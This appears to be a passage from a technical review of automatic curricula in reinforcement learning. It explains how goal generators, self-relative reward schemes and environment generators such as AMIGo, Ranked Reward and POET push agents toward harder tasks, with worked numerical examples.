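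They also warned that difficulty is a poor guide to usefulness. Teaching a self-driving car to do flips would be new and challenging but not beneficial. So they added an optional loss that draws the setter toward a list of tasks people actually want. In one test, the list was pairs of 12 bright colours. A solver that practised only on these learned nothing, because it almost never succeeded. A solver trained with the ordinary setter learned them eventually, and one trained with the extra loss learned them much sooner.

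### Alice and Bob

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017), Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues had one agent set tasks by performing them. Two policies, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling the same body. Alice moves around and then stops. In one version, the environment resets and Bob must reach the state where Alice stopped. In the other, he starts from where she stopped and must undo what she did.

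If Alice takes *t*<sub>A</sub> steps and Bob takes *t*<sub>B</sub>, their rewards are

*R*<sub>B</sub> = −γ *t*<sub>B</sub> and *R*<sub>A</sub> = γ max(0, *t*<sub>B</sub> − *t*<sub>A</sub>),

where γ is a scaling constant. Bob does best by finishing quickly, and Alice does best when Bob takes much longer than she did. If Bob fails, the algorithm sets *t*<sub>B</sub> to whatever remained of the episode after Alice's turn. The table uses the settings from one of the experiments, with γ = 0.1 and a limit of 80 steps for the two turns together.

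| Alice's steps | What Bob does | *t*<sub>B</sub> | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Succeeds in 10 steps | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | Succeeds in 25 steps | 25 | 1.5 |
| 10 | Fails | 70 | 6 |
| 30 | Fails | 50 | 2 |
| 45 | Fails | 35 | 0 |

Alice therefore gets the most reward by finding the shortest task that Bob can't do. Such a task is probably just beyond his current ability, so he has a good chance of learning it. Once he learns it, Alice gets no reward for it and has to find another.

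Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that this process has an end. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and no randomness, and that neither player can improve while the other stays the same. If Alice were still earning a reward on some task, Bob would be slower than she is and could improve by taking a faster route. That contradicts the assumption, so Alice must be earning nothing. If Bob were still slow on a task that Alice never sets, she could earn a reward by setting it, which also contradicts the assumption. Bob must therefore have learned the fastest route between every pair of states, which leaves Alice no task that would earn her a reward.

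In a small maze with a light switch, a key and a door, Alice set harder tasks over time, at first touching no objects, then one, then two, and then three. In a simulation of a swimming worm, however, the results fell short of what this argument predicts, and she mostly taught Bob to swim in one direction. Her reward leads her toward the single hardest task she can find and does not encourage variety. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest using several Alices who have to behave differently.

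Self-play helped Bob learn other tasks. In the strategy game StarCraft, he learned faster how to produce soldiers than he did with a bonus for exploring, and ended up producing more. On the worm and on a task of driving a car out of a valley, he learned at least as fast as the best earlier methods, with similar final results. These comparisons leave out the self-play episodes, on the grounds that they use no reward from the environment. Florensa and colleagues, who found self-play slower than Goal GAN, point out that Alice needs about as many attempts as Bob, and that their own graphs also leave out her attempts.

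### AMIGo's rising threshold

*Learning with AMIGo* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020) has the most explicit escalation rule of the period. Its goal generator, the teacher, does not act in the environment. The teacher picks a square on a grid based on the starting state, and the solver, or student, must change what is on that square by moving there or by moving or altering the object on it. The student's reward for reaching the goal falls from 1 toward 0.1 as it uses up its time, which encourages it to finish quickly.

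The teacher's reward depends on a threshold, *t*\*. If the student reaches the goal in *t*⁺ steps, the teacher receives

- +0.7 if *t*⁺ ≥ *t*\*, and
- −0.3 if *t*⁺ < *t*\*, or if the student never reaches the goal.

Whenever the student reaches goals in more than *t*\* steps ten times in a row, *t*\* goes up by 1. Campero and colleagues describe no rule for lowering it.

The trace below uses invented numbers and starts with a threshold of 5. It counts a fresh run of ten successes for each increase.

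| Stage | *t*\* at start | Goal the teacher sets | What the student does | Teacher's reward | *t*\* at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | A square 2 steps away | Arrives in 2 steps | −0.3 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | The far wall, 7 steps away | Takes 11 steps, 30 times in a row | +0.7 each time | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | The same wall | Learns the direct route and takes 7 | −0.3 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | The next room, 12 steps away through a door | Never gets there | −0.3 | 8 |
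| 5 | 8 | The same room | Learns to open the door and takes 20 steps, 50 times in a row | +0.7 each time | 13 |
| 6 | 13 | The same room | Learns the direct route and takes 12 | −0.3 | 13 |

In stage 3, the far wall stops earning the teacher a reward because the student has become faster and its earlier successes have raised the threshold. At the original threshold of 5, the teacher could have kept collecting 0.7 for a 7-step walk indefinitely. The same thing happens with the next room in stage 6, so the teacher now needs a goal that takes at least 13 steps, perhaps a square behind a locked door.

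The real runs went through similar phases. The teacher began with nearby squares, moved on to goals in other rooms, and later set goals that required the student to move obstacles or use objects. Between these advances, the student at times became too good and the teacher's reward dropped.

Campero and colleagues tested AMIGo on six tasks in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms, keys and doors that change in every episode. The student also had an external goal, such as finding a ball in a locked room. On the three easier tasks, AMIGo did about as well as the best methods that reward novelty. On the three hardest, its average reward was 0.54, 0.44 and 0.17, where a perfect score is a little under 1. The best competing method scored 0.23 on the first and 0 on the other two. Asymmetric self-play scored 0 on all six, although it learned in simpler grids.

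These averages hide large differences between runs. On the hardest task, AMIGo succeeded in one run out of five.

The teacher's own rule was also not enough to solve the hard tasks. In the full version, the teacher received a share of the external reward whenever the student completed the real task. Without that share, the agent failed on all four of the harder tasks and needed 240 million steps instead of 7 million on one of the easier ones. Removing another bonus for choosing squares whose contents change between episodes had a similar effect.

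Campero and colleagues share the external reward with the teacher because the threshold rule would otherwise penalise it for setting the task the designers cared about once the student could do that task quickly. The teacher would then have to steer the student away from it.

### Goals the agent rarely reaches

Other researchers chose goals by rarity. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, trained a generative model on the states that the agent had visited, but gave extra weight to unusual ones. If *q*(*s*) is the model's estimate of how common state *s* is, the weight is

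*w*(*s*) = *q*(*s*)<sup>α</sup>, with α between −1 and 0.

The agent draws its goals from the reweighted model, visits new states while pursuing them, and then retrains the model. Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020) went further with MEGA (Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration). Their agent chooses its goal from the outcomes it has already achieved, picking the one in the least explored area and excluding any it estimates to be beyond its current ability.

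Suppose the throwing robot has made 1,000 throws and treats the three distance ranges below as possible goals. The table shows how often it would choose each goal under each rule.

| Distance | Past throws | Skew-Fit, α = −0.5 | Skew-Fit, α = −1 | MEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 90% | 70% | 33% | 0% |
| 5–6 m | 9% | 22% | 33% | 0% |
| 6–7 m | 1% | 7% | 33% | 100% |

Both rules favour outcomes the robot has seldom reached, and neither measures difficulty. The robot aims for 6 to 7 metres because it has seldom thrown that far, which is because such throws are difficult for it. When it aims for 6.9 metres, the ball will sometimes land at 7.1, which then becomes the rarest outcome and the next goal. If the robot had seldom thrown a ball backwards, the rules would favour backward throws just as much.

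Pong, Dalal and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, Skew-Fit's goals converge to a uniform distribution over all the states the agent can reach. They also used Skew-Fit to teach a physical robot to open a door from camera images, without writing a reward function for the task. Pitis, Chan and colleagues reported that MEGA needed about a tenth as much practice as the best earlier methods on tasks such as navigating mazes and stacking blocks.

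AMIGo's teacher already followed a rule that pushed it toward harder goals, and a bonus for novel goals added little. When Campero and colleagues included the bonus, the agent learned one of the six tasks faster, learned four more slowly, and failed on the hardest.

### Progress over groups of goals

*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2019) applied SAGG-RIAC's learning-progress rule to neural networks. The algorithm takes a list of *modules*, kinds of goal that an engineer defines, instead of dividing one goal space into regions. For a simulated robot arm, one network learned all the modules, including reaching a position, pushing a cube, picking it up and stacking it on another.

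The algorithm picks module *i* with probability

*p*<sub>i</sub> = ε ÷ *N* + (1 − ε) × |LP<sub>i</sub>| ÷ Σ<sub>j</sub> |LP<sub>j</sub>|,

where *N* is the number of modules, LP is the recent change in the agent's success rate on a module, and ε is the share of choices made at random. Suppose there are four modules and ε is 0.2. Each module then gets at least 5% of the practice. If the robot is improving only at pushing, that module gets 85%. Later, its progress might be 0.02 on pushing and 0.06 on picking up, and zero on the other two. Pushing then drops to 25% and picking up rises to 65%.

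The arm worked through the modules roughly in order of difficulty and returned to ones it was forgetting. The algorithm also coped with modules about cubes the arm could not reach. Within a module, however, it chose goals at random, so it progressed from one kind of task to the next but not from easier to harder pushes.

### Why designers push toward difficulty

Designers push goal generators toward difficult goals because the generators otherwise tend to choose easy ones. If AMIGo's teacher were rewarded whenever the student succeeded, its best strategy would be to always name a square right beside the student. *Hindsight Experience Replay*, which treats whatever state the agent reaches as a goal, has a milder form of this problem. Campero and colleagues note that the method keeps rewarding the agent for easily reached states late in training and gives it no explicit reason to explore beyond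 its current reach.

Two experiments removed the pressure to choose goals at the edge of the agent's ability. Sukhbaatar and colleagues put Bob in a corridor with 25 positions and replaced Alice with a policy that moved left or right at random. This helped Bob at first but later held him back, because a random walker seldom gets far and so Bob never practised long trips. Florensa and colleagues tested a version of Goal GAN that imitated every goal the robot had attempted, whether or not it was of intermediate difficulty. Random noise still spread the goals outward, but the robot learned more slowly because the spread did not depend on what it could do.

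Convenience was also part of the reason for making the threshold rise automatically. Campero and colleagues found that a fixed *t*\* was enough to make the goals harder, but they had to choose its value carefully for each environment. Letting *t*\* rise with the student's successes removed that need.

### Where the climb ends

| Method | Where the goals come from | What ends the climb |
|---|---|---|
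| Goal GAN | Positions within fixed coordinates | The agent reliably reaches every position it can, so the band is empty |
| Setter-solver | Anything the setter can express, with a pull toward what the solver has achieved | The solver masters the goals that the environment allows |
| Asymmetric self-play | States Alice has reached herself | Bob is as fast as Alice, or the episode is too short for longer tasks |
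| AMIGo | Squares on the grid | The size of the grid and the length of an episode |
| Skew-Fit and MEGA | Outcomes the agent has reached, or ones like them | The agent has visited everything it can reach about equally often |
| CURIOUS | A list of modules | Progress stops on every module |

In most rows, the limit comes from the environment or an engineer's list, but in asymmetric self-play it comes from Alice's reward, which falls to zero once Bob can match her.

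AMIGo has no such stopping point. Its threshold cannot rise past the length of an episode, but it can rise past the longest trip a skilled student needs to make. If that happens, the teacher loses 0.3 whichever square it picks as the goal, and the threshold does not come back down. The teacher's reward would then differ between goals only because of the external reward and the bonus for changing squares.

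The limits on a teacher's goals can also change while the rule for rewarding it stays the same. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) kept AMIGo's teacher reward but replaced grid squares with goals described in language, so the teacher could choose among more kinds of task.

### Goals that are hard only by chance

Any rule that selects goals by difficulty can select ones the agent fails only through bad luck, as the 10–90 rule did with the throwing robot in gusty wind. Florensa and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that, if an agent can reach a goal at all, some policy can reach it reliably. Their method, Goal GAN, depends on this assumption because it keeps training on each goal until the agent reaches it consistently. If success at a goal were a coin flip, Goal GAN would label that goal intermediate after four attempts 87.5% of the time.

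Alice and Bob have a similar weakness, because the argument that Alice ends up earning nothing depends on the environment having no randomness. Suppose a door in their maze opens and closes at random. Alice finds it open, walks through and stops. Bob finds it closed and has to wait, so Alice earns a reward even if Bob already plays perfectly, and she could keep earning such rewards throughout training.

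In AMIGo, chance affects the teacher's reward more than it affects the threshold. If the student reaches a goal slowly enough to meet the threshold with probability *p* and otherwise fails, the teacher's expected reward is 0.7*p* − 0.3(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.3. A coin-flip goal therefore earns the teacher 0.2 on average, while a goal the student has mastered earns −0.3. The threshold rises only after ten successes in a row, which would take about 19 attempts on average with a 90% chance of success and about 2,046 with a 50% chance. The teacher could therefore keep proposing a coin-flip goal, but this would rarely raise the threshold.

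A fluke could lead MEGA to set a poor goal. If one gust carries a ball to 9 metres, that distance becomes the rarest outcome on record, and MEGA will tend to choose it unless the robot's estimate of its own ability rules it out.

An experiment by Racanière and colleagues bears on this problem, although they did not present it that way. They recoloured the room at random in each episode, using only two colours, so most goals were impossible in most rooms. One version of the setter could see the room before choosing a goal, and the other could not. For the setter that could not see the room, a goal's success rate depended partly on which room came up. A colour might be easy to find in half the rooms and absent from the rest, which would look like intermediate difficulty. The solver did better with the setter that could see the room, but it did much better with either setter than with random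 goals. Outcomes that one goal generator cannot predict may be predictable for another that has more information.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still favours goals of intermediate difficulty but measures difficulty in new ways. Salt and Gallagher (2025), in *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to predict which states the agent is likely to visit next. The algorithm samples about a thousand possible goals, ranks them by the likelihood the network predicts, and picks one between a lower and an upper cut-off. It does not need repeated attempts at each goal.

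In one version, both cut-offs shift toward less likely goals after a success and back after a failure, so the difficulty can fall as well as rise. The designer sets a target success rate, but oddly, the published formula makes the shift largest when the agent is exactly on target, and only the latest result decides its direction. Leaving aside an extra factor for streaks, the cut-offs would settle where the agent succeeds about half the time, whatever target the designer chose.

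Salt and Gallagher also tried a score that combines three of the earlier ideas. It adds *p*(1 − *p*), the recent change in *p*, and the distance to the nearest known goal, where *p* is the network's estimate of how likely the goal is.

In a test maze with 72 goals, the agent reached 27% of them with fixed cut-offs, compared with 19% when it practised on random goals. With moving cut-offs alone, it reached 20%, but combining them with a preference for likelier goals raised this to 35%, and combining them with the three-part score raised it to 30%. These figures come from the best three runs of a search over settings, with only 150,000 training steps each, so they are closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

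With fixed cut-offs, the three best runs discarded the least likely 17% to 37% of goals but only the most likely 1% to 8%. In this maze, avoiding hopeless goals seems to have mattered more than avoiding easy ones.

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) changed when the algorithm measures difficulty. The earlier methods measure whether the agent can reach a goal now. The paper's system, ULEE, gives the agent several episodes to work on a goal and defines difficulty as its failure rate in the last few. Suppose an agent misses a goal 20 times, works out what to do, then succeeds in 8 of its last 10 attempts. The goal looks impossible from the first attempts, but ULEE gives it a difficulty of 0.2. That is within the 0.1 to 0.9 range that the paper takes from Goal GAN, so the agent keeps training on it.

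ULEE also resembles asymmetric self-play. A separate search policy explores each environment and earns more reward for reaching states that are harder for the agent. A third network estimates how hard each state is, so the agent doesn't have to try them all. The algorithm then picks a goal at random from the candidates inside the difficulty band. Unlike the earlier agents, this one isn't told its goal and has to discover it by trying things and noticing when it gets a reward.

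Pappalardo trained the agent this way in small grid worlds and then gave it tasks it had not seen. Within 20 episodes, it reached more than twice as many of the goals as a random policy or an agent trained with DIAYN, an earlier method for learning skills without rewards. Measuring difficulty after practice helped more as the tasks became harder. But in two of the three sets of tasks, the agent still earned no reward on 60% of the tasks, even after a few episodes to adapt.

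The designer still decided what counted as a goal. In one version, a goal was the number of objects of each kind on the grid, and in another it was the exact layout of the grid and the agent's position. On a door-unlocking task, the agent scored 0.75 after training on object counts and 0.02 after training on exact layouts. On a task that required crossing a large empty room, the agent trained on layouts did better, scoring 0.53 against 0.23, though the scores varied widely between runs. Pappalardo suggests that models trained on images and text could make part of this choice by proposing goals and specifying the rewards for them.

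## 2018 to 2022: scores to beat that rise with the agent's own record

Goal GAN and AMIGo pick places to reach or objects to move. Many tasks instead give only a score for each attempt, such as how tightly the agent packed a box. In 2018, researchers began giving agents a score to aim for. In two designs, the target comes from the agent's own past scores, so it rises as the agent improves. A third study set the target by hand to test how higher and lower targets affect learning.

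### Ranked Reward

A program that learns Go by playing against itself always faces an equal opponent, so it wins some games and loses others. A packing puzzle has no opponent, so *Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) has the agent compete against its own recent scores.

The agent had to fit a set of blocks into the smallest possible box. Its score was the surface of an ideal cube with the same volume as the blocks, divided by the surface of the box it needed, so a perfect packing scored 1. The algorithm keeps a list of recent scores, 250 in the experiments, and sets a bar at a chosen percentile. At the 75th percentile, about three quarters of the recent scores are below the bar. It then replaces each new score with

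- +1 if the score beats the bar or is a perfect 1,
- −1 if the score is below the bar, and
- +1 or −1 at random if the score equals the bar and is less than 1.

The random tie-break is there on purpose. If matching the bar counted as a win, the agent could keep winning without getting any better.

Suppose the list holds only ten scores, from oldest to newest: 0.74, 0.70, 0.78, 0.72, 0.82, 0.75, 0.80, 0.76, 0.88 and 0.84. The score nearest the 75th percentile is the third highest, 0.82. Each new score replaces the oldest before the algorithm calculates the score to beat.

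| New score | Three highest on the list | Bar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.88, 0.84, 0.82 | 0.82 | |
| 0.86 | 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 | 0.84 | Win |
| 0.87 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.86 | 0.86 | Win |
| 0.90 | 0.90, 0.88, 0.87 | 0.87 | Win |
| 0.86 | 0.90, 0.88, 0.87 | 0.87 | Loss |

A score of 0.86 wins at first but loses three puzzles later. But if the next ten packings all scored 0.80, the higher scores would drop off the list and the score to beat would fall to 0.80. An agent whose scores neither improve nor decline wins about a quarter of the time, whether it typically scores 0.5 or 0.9.

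Laterre and colleagues trained agents on puzzles with ten blocks, setting the score to beat at the 50th, 75th or 90th percentile of the agent's recent scores. All three versions learned faster than the same algorithm without ranking, and the 75th percentile did best. The researchers suggest that the plain algorithm struggled to tell a perfect score of 1 from a near miss of 0.96, whereas ranking can turn those scores into rewards of +1 and −1.

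Using a search through possible moves, the agent beat a standard packing heuristic and, on larger puzzles, a commercial solver. The solver found the best packings for ten blocks, but with more blocks it sometimes barely found a valid packing within five minutes.

Without search, the networks' results were more mixed. On three-dimensional puzzles with 50 blocks, the ranked networks scored between 0.82 and 0.84, compared with 0.76 for the unranked one. In two dimensions the differences were small, and the 75th-percentile network did slightly worse than the unranked one at every size.

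One weakness is that the list can mix easy and hard puzzles, so a good packing of an awkward set of blocks can count as a loss. This mattered little here because the puzzles were about equally difficult.

*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) uses a graded version for two-player games. A player's reward is the fraction of recent games by similar players that its result beats, which gives the player a reason to win by more. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of such methods outside games, lists three publications that used ranked reward. It describes the benefit of simpler forms of self-competition as unclear, since an agent can usually learn from its absolute score instead.

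### Upside-down reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed making the reward an input to the agent instead of something it learns to maximise. The agent receives a command such as "get 40 points in the next 30 steps" and learns to carry it out. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) built a working version in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*.

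If the agent once collected 40 points in the last 30 steps of an episode, the algorithm treats what the agent did at the start of those steps as a correct response to the command "get 40 points in 30 steps." This is the same method as replaying a missed shot with a different goal. While acting, the agent updates the command at each step by subtracting the reward it just received from the points still to get and one step from the time left.

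Nothing so far pushes the agent toward high scores, so Srivastava and colleagues added two things that do. The agent trains only on the best episodes it has had so far, and before each round of exploration the algorithm writes new commands from them:

1. It selects a fixed number of episodes with the highest returns (total rewards).
2. It sets the time limit to their average length.
3. It draws the desired return at random between *M* and *M* + *S*, where *M* is the mean of their returns and *S* is the standard deviation, a measure of how far apart they are.

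The table follows two rounds with invented numbers, using the five best episodes.

| | New returns | Five best so far | *M* | *S* | Next commands ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 100, 110, 120, 130, 140 | 120 | 14.1 | 120 to 134.1 |
| Round 1 | 96, 118, 128, 136, 150 | 128, 130, 136, 140, 150 | 136.8 | 7.9 | 136.8 to 144.7 |
| Round 2 | 120, 135, 141, 143, 146 | 140, 141, 143, 146, 150 | 144 | 3.6 | 144 to 147.6 |

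The commands rise because the agent sometimes beats its earlier best episodes. The bottom of the range never falls because the record keeps the best episodes regardless of age, so a lucky episode can stay in the record indefinitely. The range also narrows as the best episodes become more alike. After round 2, its top is below the agent's best return of 150.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, with 20 runs each. It clearly beat two standard algorithms at dodging fireballs in a video game and matched or beat three at swimming. It learned to land a spacecraft, but one standard algorithm did better. It was much slower at learning to balance a double pendulum. When they gave all the reward at the end of each episode, the standard algorithms became slow or unstable, or failed, while upside-down reinforcement learning kept much of its performance.

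They also tested whether a trained agent follows the number in the command or gets as high a return as it can. They asked a spacecraft-landing agent for many different returns, and the returns it achieved correlated with the requested ones at about 0.98. So an agent that had spent most of its later training near the maximum could still aim for a modest score. Some agents failed to produce very low returns, which they had trained on only early in training. The pressure toward higher scores therefore comes mostly from the rules for choosing episodes and commands, and a person can replace the commands after training.

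Schmidhuber also proposed commands of the form "get more than this much". In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) showed that agents could learn to follow commands that state a relation to a number, though only in two simple settings.

### Aspirations and expectations

Psychologists had long studied people's levels of aspiration. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used simulated agents to ask why people compare what they have with what they want, even when it makes them unhappy. In their simulations, the designer judges an agent by its *objective* reward, such as the food it finds, but the agent learns from a *subjective* reward:

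*f* = *w*<sub>1</sub> *r* + *w*<sub>2</sub> (*r* − *Q*) + *w*<sub>3</sub> (*r* − ρ).

Here *r* is the objective reward, *Q* is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it just took, and ρ (rho) is its aspiration level. The second term rewards the agent for doing better than it expected, and the third for doing better than its aspiration level. The weights, from 0 to 1, set how much each term counts.

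The main environment was a 7×7 grid with walls. One square held food, worth +1 for every step the agent spent there. Some squares held poison, worth −1, and others were traps that were hard to leave. All other squares were worth 0. Dubey and colleagues tried every combination of terms on 100 such grids, searched for the best weights and aspiration level, and compared the total objective reward each agent collected in its lifetime.

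| Version of the 7 × 7 grid | Steps in a lifetime | Objective only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay on the food | 2,500 | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Reaching the food moves the agent to a random square | 12,500 | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food changes place every 1,250 steps | 5,000 | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

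The comparing agents collected about 1.6, 2 and 3.2 times as much reward as the ordinary ones. These ratios compare total reward, not learning speed, but in the first version the difference comes mostly from how long the agents took to settle on the food. An agent on the food from the first step could earn at most 2,500; the comparing agent fell about 400 short of that and the ordinary one about 1,180 short. The comparing agents had one more setting to tune, which gave them some advantage in a search for the best settings.

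Comparing reward with an aspiration helps an agent find food at the far end of a corridor of four squares. If the aspiration is 0.95, the agent gets 0 − 0.95 = −0.95 on the first square. The next square looks better because the agent has not tried it and its value is still the initial 0. The agent therefore keeps moving until it reaches the food, where it gets 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 and stays. An ordinary agent gets 0 on every empty square and has to find the food by wandering.

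Comparison also made it easier for the agent to leave the food square when the food moved. The ordinary agent's estimate for that square had climbed toward 100, so the agent kept returning long after the square was empty. The comparing agent's estimate had climbed only toward 5 and soon dropped below those of other squares.

In an environment like this, subtracting the same number from every reward changes how the agent learns, but not which behaviour is best over a fixed number of steps. A badly chosen number can make the agent learn worse. With an aspiration of −0.1, every empty square gives +0.1, so the agent has no reason to look for food. If the aspiration is too high, every square looks bad and the agent may settle into a poor route.

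Another problem appeared on a 13 × 13 grid, where food was harder to find. In one version, reaching the food always sent the agent back to the start. Each return lowered the agent's estimate of the starting square, until it began avoiding the food so that it wouldn't be sent back. It then took three steps to reach the food from the square beside it, instead of one. Adding the expectation term raised the agent's total from 132 to 145, because the agent now expected the start to be bad and it turned out better than expected. Lowering the aspiration by 10% halfway through the agent's life raised the total by the same amount.

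Dubey and colleagues then tested agents on a simpler task, choosing repeatedly among ten slot machines with different average payouts. The best machine paid 1 on average, but the fixed aspiration that worked best was 3.5, which no machine could regularly meet. An agent with this aspiration collected 6% more than an ordinary one, and an agent whose aspiration rose in stages from 2 to 3.5 collected 9% more. A standard exploration algorithm that tracks uncertainty did better than both.

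When all ten machines paid almost the same, the comparing agents and the ordinary agent each collected about 4,790 in reward, but the comparing agents' subjective reward was much lower throughout. Dubey and colleagues treat subjective reward as a simple stand-in for happiness, and describe the comparing agents as dissatisfied without any benefit.

In the last test, the machines' average payouts drifted at random for 5,000 steps. The most successful agent started with an aspiration of 1.5 and raised it by 0.005 at every step. It collected 34,609 on average, compared with 32,220 for the ordinary agent and 30,880 for one with a fixed aspiration, although results varied widely between runs. By the end, its aspiration would have reached 26.5, while the best of the ten machines would typically be paying about 11. Its subjective reward kept falling even though it collected more than the others.

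### What would stop the target from rising

In Ranked Reward, the score to beat cannot exceed 1, because that is the highest score the puzzle allows. Laterre and colleagues added a separate limit by counting a perfect score as a win. Without that rule, an agent that packed every box perfectly would tie its own score to beat and get +1 or −1 at random, so it would have no steady reason to keep packing perfectly.

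The clause works only if a perfect score is possible. Laterre and colleagues ensured this by cutting their blocks from a whole square or cube, and they list as a limitation that they had no puzzles with gaps. If the best packing of a different set of blocks scored 0.93, an agent that always found it would keep getting random rewards.

Wang, Preuss and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling Morpion Solitaire with AlphaZero-like Ranked Reward Reinforcement Learning*, left the clause out. In this pencil-and-paper game, the player extends a pattern of circles by drawing lines of five, and the score is the number of moves. Nobody knows the best possible score, but it is provably at most 121. Their agent reached 67, one short of the best human score and 15 short of the computer record. They warn that a short list of recent scores can easily fill with scores near 67, leaving training stuck there. The score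 to beat can therefore stop rising well below the best possible score because the agent has stopped improving.

The commands in upside-down reinforcement learning have no ceiling during training. The desired return can exceed what the task allows while the best episodes still have different returns. Once those returns are all the same, *S* is zero and the algorithm sets the desired return to what the agent already achieves. This would happen at the maximum, and it could also happen below it if the agent got stuck. Srivastava and colleagues cap the desired return at an estimate of the maximum only when they evaluate the agent. The cap deals with penalties, which raise the desired return because the agent subtracts each reward from it.

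Schmidhuber suggested two other ways to choose the desired reward. One is to use a known upper bound on what the agent could get, which builds a limit into the target. The other is to use twice the most the agent has ever got or a positive constant, whichever is larger. An agent with a record of 100 would then aim for 200, and if it raised its record to 150, it would aim for 300. Once it reached the highest possible reward, its target would stay at twice that amount.

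In the simulations by Dubey and colleagues, aspirations follow a schedule set by the designer, so neither the agent's record nor the best possible score limits them. The aspiration that rose by 0.005 per step stopped rising only because the simulation ended. Dubey and colleagues suggest that future agents might learn their own aspiration levels. They also mention a controller that would keep an agent's happiness high once its performance passed a chosen threshold, which would build a limit into the rule.

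### Self-relative rewards in 2026

Several methods described in 2026 compare an agent's attempts with each other instead of with a record of past scores. In *SCOPE* (2026), successful attempts at a task earn a bonus for being shorter than other successes in the same batch. The average bonus is always the same, and only the ratios between lengths matter, so successes of 10, 20 and 40 steps earn the same bonuses as successes of 5, 10 and 20. No length counts as short enough, and the pressure to shorten attempts disappears only when all the successes are equally long.

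*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains software-engineering agents with rewards adjusted by how the agent ranks its own attempts. It limits the adjustment so that an attempt that passes the automatic check always earns more than one that fails. SRPO, a robot-training method described in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026), scores failed attempts by comparing them with successes from the same batch. Both methods use an outside test to decide what counts as success, and the comparisons only add detail.

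*RetroAgent* (2026) keeps a record of the best group-level performance so far on each task. It scores each attempt's progress and gives a bonus only for the amount above that record. With a record of 0.5, attempts that score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 earn bonuses of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Keeping a separate record for each task avoids Ranked Reward's problem with puzzles of unequal difficulty. If the progress score has a maximum, no further bonus is possible on a task once its record reaches that maximum. The record never falls, so an agent that got worse at a task would earn no bonus for relearning it. SAGG-RIAC, by contrast, sends a robot back to practise skills it has lost.

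## 2019 to 2024: programs that generate harder environments

Goal GAN, AMIGo and Ranked Reward make the agent's target harder without changing its surroundings. From 2019, several research groups built generators that keep the task the same, such as walking to the far end of a course, and change the environment. These generators vary the ground the agent has to cross, the weight of the object in its fingers or the walls of a maze. Researchers call one specific version of an environment a *level*.

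Levels, like goals, can be too easy or impossible, so the generator still has to find the useful levels in between. This is harder than choosing a throwing distance because a maze has a huge number of possible layouts, and moving one wall can make an easy maze impossible.

### POET: obstacle courses and the agents that cross them

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. A course can have gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. The walker scores points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points.

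POET starts with one flat course and one untrained agent, and builds up to 20 courses, each with its own agent. It repeats the following steps, some of them only at intervals:

1. It takes the courses whose agents score at least 200 and changes their obstacle settings at random, which produces 512 candidate courses.
2. It tests the candidates and discards any on which the agent scores below 50 or above 300. Among the rest, it favours the most novel.
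3. If there are now more than 20 courses, it retires the oldest.
4. It trains each agent on its own course.
5. It tries the agents on each other's courses. If a visiting agent does better than the resident one, a copy of the visitor takes over.

Suppose an agent scores 260 on a course with gaps up to 2 units wide. A version with gaps up to 2.4 units, on which it scores 180, passes the test because the score is between 50 and 300. A version with tall stumps, on which it falls early and scores 20, fails because it is too hard, and a version with narrower gaps, on which it scores 310, fails because it is too easy. The 50–300 band serves the same purpose as the throwing robot's 10–90 rule and has the same drawback, which is that a person had to choose the numbers for this particular walker.

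Wang and colleagues took three of the courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained agents on them from scratch, five times each. The best scores on the three courses were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The agents had learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still, because that avoids the penalty for falling. A curriculum that moved step by step from flat ground to the chosen course, with the same amount of computing, often succeeded on the easier courses but not on the harder ones.

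The comparison favours POET because every target was a course that POET had already solved. It is evidence that a single path of rising difficulty can miss skills that many parallel paths find, but not that POET would reach a course somebody else had picked. Wang and colleagues say that POET can't guarantee this.

When Wang and colleagues switched off transfers between courses, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category. In one run with transfers, the agent on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch, which worked well enough there. POET moved a copy of it to a course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright agent back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching agent after the same amount of training. About half of all attempts to replace a course's agent with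 one from another course succeeded.

Wang and colleagues noted that POET could eventually "max out" the difficulty of its courses, because each obstacle had a maximum size. The walker's body was also fixed, which limited how wide a gap it could jump. Harder courses took longer to solve. POET needed about 640 iterations to solve a course in the easiest of the three hard categories, 1,180 in the next and 2,180 in the hardest.

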